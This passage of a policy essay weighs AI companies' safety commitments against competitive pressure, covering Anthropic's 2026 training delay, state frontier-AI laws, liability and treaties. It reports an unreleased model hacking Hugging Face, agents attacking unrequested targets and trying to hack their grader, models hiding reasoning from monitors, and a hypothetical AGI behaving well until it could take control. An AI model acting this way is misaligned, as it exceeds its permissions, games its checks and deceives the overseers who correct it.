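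If a rival is careless, one company's caution does little to stop people who want help making a weapon, because they can use the rival's model instead. Caution does still reduce the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control, because each company's system is a separate source of danger. Suppose a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is about 6%. If the careful company loosens its safeguards until its risk is 4%, the combined risk rises to about 9%, even though it is still more careful than its rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out that change, provided the company could estimate the risk and was honest about it.

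Anthropic's unconditional plans are firmest where the safeguards already exist. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Newer versions of those classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs. The most demanding threshold covers models that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. For these models, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on that level of security, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish reports on the results. Nobody can promise a result that depends on unfinished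 research, but a promise at this threshold would probably also be the most expensive to keep.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but that dropping them openly shows more integrity than quietly breaking them later. The revision still weakens Anthropic's future promises, because employees, customers and rivals who relied on the old commitment now know that the company can rewrite a promise before it becomes expensive to keep.

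OpenAI also said in August 2026, after a serious security incident, that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In May, it had published a separate document about its duties under Californian and European law. That document covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. Such legal duties apply regardless of what rivals do, unless the law contains an exception.

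### Which promises companies kept

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including on outside testing, security and public reporting. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored each company on the evidence it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, averaging 17%. That score may be too low for companies that protect their weights well but keep the details secret from thieves.

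The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people. The grades are a panel of experts' judgments and depend heavily on what companies disclose. They are more useful for comparing companies than for estimating how much any of them gave up for safety.

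Testing deadlines give more direct evidence. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had found that some testers got only days, while one GPT-4 tester had six months. OpenAI was automating more of its tests, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily worse. But outside testers who look for unexpected behaviour can't speed up their work in the same way, and giving them several months is a long delay for a developer in a close race.

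Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. The company described the early version as experimental, although anyone could use it. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. These cases suggest that companies sometimes won't delay a launch even for cheap safety measures, since writing a report costs very little compared with training a model. Neither case is evidence that a model was dangerous.

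In July 2023, OpenAI made an expensive promise, pledging a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was expensive because computing power is what a company most needs to train new models and serve customers. People familiar with the team said the following year that it never received anywhere near that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, whose three alignment taxes appear earlier, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

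Anthropic kept one of its safety promises partly by changing it. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The extra filters added to its costs. But eight days earlier, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered some attacks by employees with sophisticated skills or state backing. The change may have been reasonable, but it came just when the company needed to meet the standard.

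Anthropic has also met at least one goal early. In February 2026, with only moderate confidence of succeeding, it set out to build an internal method of finding ways past its filters that would match everything outside participants in its reward programme could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. But better filters also help Anthropic sell powerful models, and the company itself judged whether it had met the goal.

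### The call to slow down

Slowing the development of new models is a safety measure that requires a greater sacrifice, because it puts a company's lead at risk. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this development. The signatories included OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman.

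OpenAI was the first of the companies discussed here to accept a substantial delay that year, but only after an accident during internal testing, in which an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also found that its next system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

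In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

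He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently enough for researchers to learn much about how they might misbehave. He argued that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but their presence doesn't slow it down much. Slowing development, the most expensive part of the plan, still depended on other companies and governments.

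Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the day the essay appeared, and lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had dissented two days earlier. These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. In both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would rather everyone held back than everyone raced, so a leader who intended to cheat could endorse the plan as warmly as one who did not.

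On November 24, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees still doubted that their companies were being careful enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

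Employees who understood the danger also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. The employees are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell what share of the staff they represent. But unlike most of the company's critics, they had seen the unreleased models.

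Amodei gave details of that delay on November 30, in a second essay that also proposed new laws. Some news reports confused the delay in training with a pause in releases, but Anthropic had taken several separate steps:

| Step | What Anthropic did | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks | An earlier start on its next generation of models |
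| Release pause | Held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Sales, and customers who may choose a rival |
| Internal limits | Restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened monitoring | Faster work inside the company |
| Waiting period | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Help from its best model in building the next |
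| Staff moves | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 others | The work they would have done on new models |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the internal limits and on the release pause, which had already delayed some launches. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several senior leaders from the teams that build the models are among those moving to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay and that the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January.

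### How much is six weeks?

According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei considers the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial". American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up almost half of its lead.

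Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The project's forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so its staff could keep improving their methods with existing models and would then start the postponed run with better methods.

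A company that delays for six weeks may lose a good deal of its lead and a great deal of revenue, yet postpone the time when the world has to deal with dangerous AI by only two to three days. The company's losses matter more for judging Anthropic's motives. How much safer the world became depends more on those two to three days and on what the company achieves in security and alignment before January. A short delay could still be worthwhile if it stops somebody from stealing the next model.

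The 14-day wait may slow progress more than the six-week delay if Anthropic maintains it, because it applies to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays from successive waits add up, but each delay is shorter than the wait itself because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

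That is still far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changes the 50 to 85 and repeats that the only safe choice is to stop the car. The comparison assumes the cliff is close. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he has said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

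Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up during the six-week pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle. Another replies that Anthropic had taken other expensive steps too, including the staff moves. A third thinks an insider would expose a fake pause. An earlier schedule, or a record of how Anthropic used its computing power in November and December, would be better evidence than any of these arguments.

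### Can good practice spread by competition?

Amodei has long defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that a company can raise standards by showing that a responsible practice is possible and then making rivals want to match it. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited came because of such a practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

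If this works, safety doesn't always make a company less competitive. A practice that helps attract scarce researchers may make a company more competitive overall, like a safe design with a negative alignment tax. Amodei accepts that competition also pushes companies to cut safety, but thinks people underestimate the pressure toward safety because it is spread over many small decisions.

Safety frameworks are probably the best example of such a spread. OpenAI published one within three months of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and other companies came later. Anthropic was not the only influence. In a May 2026 document, OpenAI says its approach draws on a proposal first introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Governments also persuaded companies to promise frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Job candidates' preferences may have helped,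 but Amodei's account of them comes from people who accepted jobs at Anthropic, not from those who turned it down because they wanted to work faster.

Recruitment is also more likely to lead rivals to copy cheap safety practices than expensive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside audits cost a company $20 million a year and attract ten researchers, each worth $3 million a year more than the people it would otherwise have hired. The audits bring in $30 million a year, so even a selfish rival would have reason to copy them. If a six-week delay costs $2 billion in lost sales, the same ten researchers offset only 1.5% of that, and a rival would need another reason to copy the delay, such as a law or a fear of disaster.

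When one company weakens its framework, the change can spread in the same way. Within about a year, the three leading companies all made some of their safeguards depend on what others did. There is no proof that they copied one another, since they faced the same competition and may have reached the same conclusion separately. But when no company offers firm commitments, a researcher who cares about them has less reason to prefer one employer over another.

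In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism and expects its effects to be good in most cases. But he suggests that candidates may mention a safety practice to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic, which could give the other company a false idea of how much the practice matters. His larger objection is that by competing with its rivals, Anthropic encourages them to build superintelligence faster as well as to match its safety practices. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate for building superintelligence.

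Another comment on StanislavKrym's post gives the argument for staying in the race. Someone at Anthropic might think that things have an 80% chance of going well if their company builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance of things going well is 70% if it stays in and 60% if it drops out. But Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. If Anthropic's presence sped everyone up enough to lower the chance by 12 percentage points whoever won, staying in would give only 58%, slightly worse than dropping out. Nobody has measured that effect, so people who agree about Anthropic's intentions can still disagree about whether it should exist.

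### Commercial self-interest

Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, thinks Amodei's concern is probably genuine but comes second to business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone taking the company public. He adds that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. He expects the company to revise its proposals if they hinder it.

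Karpf is also sceptical of evaluators who work inside the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to, under threat of heavy penalties. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 for similar work alongside its staff would have a strong reason to apply for a job there, and therefore to avoid annoying the company. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money might come from people who had invested in Anthropic.

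By late November, Anthropic had taken steps that are harder to explain as an attempt to hold back its rivals, because it accepted the training delay and the release pause alone while OpenAI and Google DeepMind remained free to sell what they liked. A better reputation may make up for part of what it gave up. Newly public companies want to look responsible, and Anthropic was facing criticism from former allies. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

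Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or they may have valued a company that avoids accidents. But weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption could have raised the price on their own, even though the company did not confirm them and some experts doubted them. One morning's trading is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

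### Evidence that could tell these explanations apart

Outsiders could judge Anthropic's motives better from its response to a rival's success than from another essay. Suppose OpenAI or Google DeepMind releases a much stronger model in January 2027, while Anthropic's security is still below the standard it set for itself. If Anthropic extends the delay and loses customers, commercial self-interest would be a poor explanation. If it lowers the standard and starts training, Karpf's prediction would look right. Outsiders would learn less if Anthropic started on time with the promised improvements in place, since both a sincere company and a calculating one might do that.

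If the race to the top works, other companies should adopt costly practices after Anthropic does, without a law or a shared accident to push them. OpenAI's pause in August isn't an example of this, because it came before Amodei's first essay and followed OpenAI's own accident. The 14-day wait is a better test because it is costly and specific enough for outsiders to recognise if another company copied it. Researchers could also ask people who turned down job offers why they did so, or check whether a company changes its practices soon after losing candidates to a more careful rival.

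By December 2026, Anthropic had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company. If they published a finding that hurt Anthropic commercially, it would be useful to know whether the company let them publish promptly, changed its plans in response, and kept giving them access afterwards. If they found nothing serious for years, that could mean the company was careful or that the evaluators were not independent enough to object.

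None of these tests would show whether the caution is enough. Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing. He thinks the company is well placed if AI safety mainly needs competent people who take the risks seriously, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the technical problems go much deeper. To judge whether the caution is enough, researchers would have to see whether the time gained produces methods that still work on stronger models. If each new model's reasoning is better hidden than the last's despite the extra staff and the delays, even a sincere company would be moving too fast.

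## What could make developers use safe designs?

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so most proposed remedies try to make caution cheaper or carelessness more expensive. The adoption condition from the first section helps to compare them. Split the cost of a safe design into $c_0$, the direct cost in staff and computing power, and $c_r$, what the developer loses to rivals that do without the design. If a government also fines developers for not using it, a developer adopts the design when

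$$c_0 + c_r < \Delta p \times L_{\text{dev}} + qF$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the design lowers the probability of disaster, $L_{\text{dev}}$ is what the developer itself would lose in one, $F$ is the fine and $q$ is the chance of having to pay it.

In the earlier example, the design cost 10 units and was worth only 5 to the developer. Suppose 3 of the 10 are direct costs and 7 are losses to rivals. Free safety software that removed the direct costs would still leave a cost of 7, so the developer would refuse. A law that made every rival use the design would leave a cost of only 3, so the developer would accept. A fine would work if $qF$ were more than 5, and liability would work if it raised $L_{\text{dev}}$ above 1,000.

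### Making safety cheaper

Shared research lowers $c_0$ for everybody. Amodei counts it among the ways Anthropic can influence its rivals, since other companies can adopt published safety methods. A company that reads how Anthropic cut the cost of its filters still has to build its own version, but it can skip the expensive designs Anthropic tried first. Ready-made tools save more of the work. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has given away Inspect, its software for testing models, since 2024.

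Companies have less reason to share a method that also improves their product or reveals how their models work. Where competition is strong, they may also use part of the savings to go faster, which is called risk compensation.

Governments could also pay for the computing power that safety research needs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", which is a much broader purpose than safety. The plan takes effect only if the state sets aside money for it, and it begins with a report by an unpaid group of 14 on what the cluster would cost and who could use it.

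A company can use a safety subsidy to free up resources for other work. If it already planned to use 30 units of computing power on safety and the government gives it 10 more for the same purpose, it can cut its own contribution to 20 and use the 10 it saved to train a bigger model. To avoid this, the government could subsidize only safety work above the company's previous level, or give the computing power to university researchers, who have no product to speed up.

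### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. This risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

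SB 53 lets each company choose its own safeguards. A company breaks the law if it promises two months of testing and does one week, but it could legally have promised only one week. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, which SB 53 would probably have allowed.

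Publishing a promise still makes it harder for a company to drop it quietly. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. But the law gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can only break promises it has made.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern with some additions. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a new state office that can make further rules, so the duties could grow without another vote. Illinois adds independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, can have no financial interest in the developer and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the auditor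 checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

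These fines are tiny compared with what a leading company can gain by moving first. By the previous section's invented figure, a six-week delay costs $2 billion in lost sales. A company that breached its own framework by skipping the delay would risk at most $3 million in New York for a repeat violation, or 0.15% of what it gained. New York's fines were originally ten times as high (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*), but even $30 million would have been 1.5%. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest" and reports that the governor had pressed for lower penalties.

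Companies have other reasons to obey the law. An official finding that a company broke its safety promises could drive away customers and staff, and might help someone suing it for negligence. But private citizens can't sue under the New York or Illinois law itself, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so enforcement depends on each state's attorney general.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring safety. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $100 billion in sales, the maximum fine is $3 billion, more than the $2 billion it would save by skipping the delay. But if the company thinks it has only a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $1.5 billion, which is less than it would save.

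The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, so the postponement matters less for AGI than it may seem. But companies that spent money to meet the old deadline gained nothing over those that waited, and they may be slower to prepare for the next one.

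### When a government can stop a release

A government can stop a developer from gaining anything from an unsafe model by keeping it off the market. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licenses. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this as licensing in practice.

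Anthropic went nineteen days without selling its best models, which probably cost it far more than any of the state fines would have. It brought the models back with an extra filter. This is some of the best evidence that governments can change a developer's behaviour quickly.

Government pressure may not reward safety in general. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the government would not say how its AI testing framework works. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't tell which safeguards would meet it. It may fix whatever alarmed officials last time, or try to stay on good terms with them.

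### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic at first supported disclosure laws rather than detailed rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to treat frontier models like aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they can fly. He wanted mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

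At the end of November he went further and proposed five principles for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
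3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to help build later ones, to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Risk assessments and evaluators would help people estimate $\Delta p$ and catch companies that cheat. The power to block a model would remove the sales that make an unsafe design attractive. A waiting period or a speed limit would reduce $c_r$, because each company would know that its rivals had to wait too. Amodei wants a law because one company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others are careful.

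Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support the risk assessments, testing and evaluators. They also want the government to be able to block models, but they doubt it can do so without the contested judgment calls that Amodei hopes to avoid, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. They would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than stop models that reach a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. Regulators can measure computing power, but they would have to argue with the company about whether its safeguards match the capability.

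They also object that the plan provides too little time. Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland thinks the world needs many years because he expects alignment to be much harder than Amodei does, so better evidence about the effect of a waiting period would not settle their disagreement.

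The proposals also need votes in Congress. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they were received coldly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor whom Stanton also interviewed, thinks Republicans may have seen the consequences of inaction and become more willing to cooperate.

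### When a company drafts its own rules

Six weeks before Amodei set out these principles, Politico published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

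Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have had to consider how this might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could act only against a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

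The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without giving the Commerce Department power to set stricter standards later. However, Hashim considers its provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics by saying that the draft bill left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about slowing down were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company also promised to revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be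 free to go further in most areas.

Public criticism seems to have changed the company's position considerably in six weeks, at least its stated position. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) warns that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and the episode also supports that warning. A developer knows better than anyone which rules would work, but it also knows which ones would hurt it least.

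### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability raises $L_{\text{dev}}$ by making the developer pay for harm to others. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei writes that companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws should not protect them from lawsuits. Neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks liability is enough by itself.

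If liability depends on reasonable care, a company that took such care may owe nothing even if its model causes a disaster. Courts often consider what other companies do when deciding what is reasonable, so if the whole industry skips an expensive safeguard, skipping it may look reasonable. Strict liability would avoid this problem by making the developer pay whether or not it was careless.

Either way, a company can't pay more than it has. In the running example, a disaster costs society 100,000 units, but the developer owns only 500. Compulsory insurance could help even if it covered a small part of the difference. Suppose the law requires the developer to buy another 1,000 units of cover. A safe design that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point would reduce the insurer's expected payout by 10. If the premium fell by the same amount, the developer would save 10 on insurance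 and 5 in expected losses of its own, which is more than the 10 the design costs. Using the design would make a disaster less likely, though victims would still recover only 1.5% of their losses if one happened.

To encourage safe designs through lower premiums, an insurer has to know how much each design reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that for a catastrophe. An insurer that charged careful and careless developers the same premium would give neither a reason to change. It might also exclude catastrophes from the policy, or promise to cover them and go bankrupt when one happened.

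American nuclear power shows the use and the limits of compulsory insurance. Since 1957, federal law has required operators to insure their reactors. They must also help pay for one another's accidents, which gives each a stake in how carefully the others work. But the insurance and the shared fund together provide only about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount.

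An AI catastrophe could easily do more damage than the company that caused it could pay for. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover only 13% of $1 trillion in damage. If AGI killed everyone, or did enough damage to stop courts and banks from working, nobody could collect compensation.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. As an invented example, suppose there are 250 such accidents for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs 100,000 units. Adding 400 units to the damages for each accident would cover the catastrophe in advance, and a developer with 500 units could pay. This works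 only if warning accidents happen, people notice them, and a court can judge how close they came to something worse. If an AGI behaved well until it could take control, there would be no warning accidents for courts to punish.

### Can companies agree to slow down?

An agreement among the leading companies to wait lowers $c_r$, because none of them falls behind the others. It can also raise $\Delta p$, because a company's caution does more good when its rivals aren't taking the same risk. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements that leave their customers worse off.

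On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Subscribers would lose from a slowdown because they would pay the same price for models that improved more slowly, but several executives can support a slowdown without having agreed to one.

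Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Agreeing not to train a larger model before March would limit what two companies sell, but warning each other about a new way past their filters would not. In his September essay, Amodei describes only some forms of coordination as legally challenging.

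Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could abuse an exemption to keep prices high or to stop a smaller rival from catching up. Guidance is harder to abuse, but it mainly describes what the regulators themselves will do. Private customers can still sue, and in the United States they can claim three times their losses.

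A law that made every company wait would avoid the problem, because companies would not need to agree with each other. Amodei's waiting period and speed limit could work this way. Each company would still need proof that the others were complying. Embedded evaluators like Anthropic's could provide some of that proof, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry.

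### Agreements between countries

A government deciding whether to make its companies use safe designs faces the same calculation as a developer, except that $c_r$ is the lead it would give up to other countries. A treaty could reduce $c_r$ if each country could check that the others were complying.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023. Most would regulate models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power, which ranges from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations depending on the proposal. SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ is higher than any of these. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but it is easier to detect and count than anything else that goes into a model because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers.

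They propose a conditional treaty that would let a developer continue above the threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. This would require countries to give up less than a ban would, but it relies on tests that researchers still consider immature. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

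Because these tests are so uncertain, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. He suggests experiments that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, its developer could proceed under Righetti's assumption but would have to wait under Miotti and Wasil's rule.

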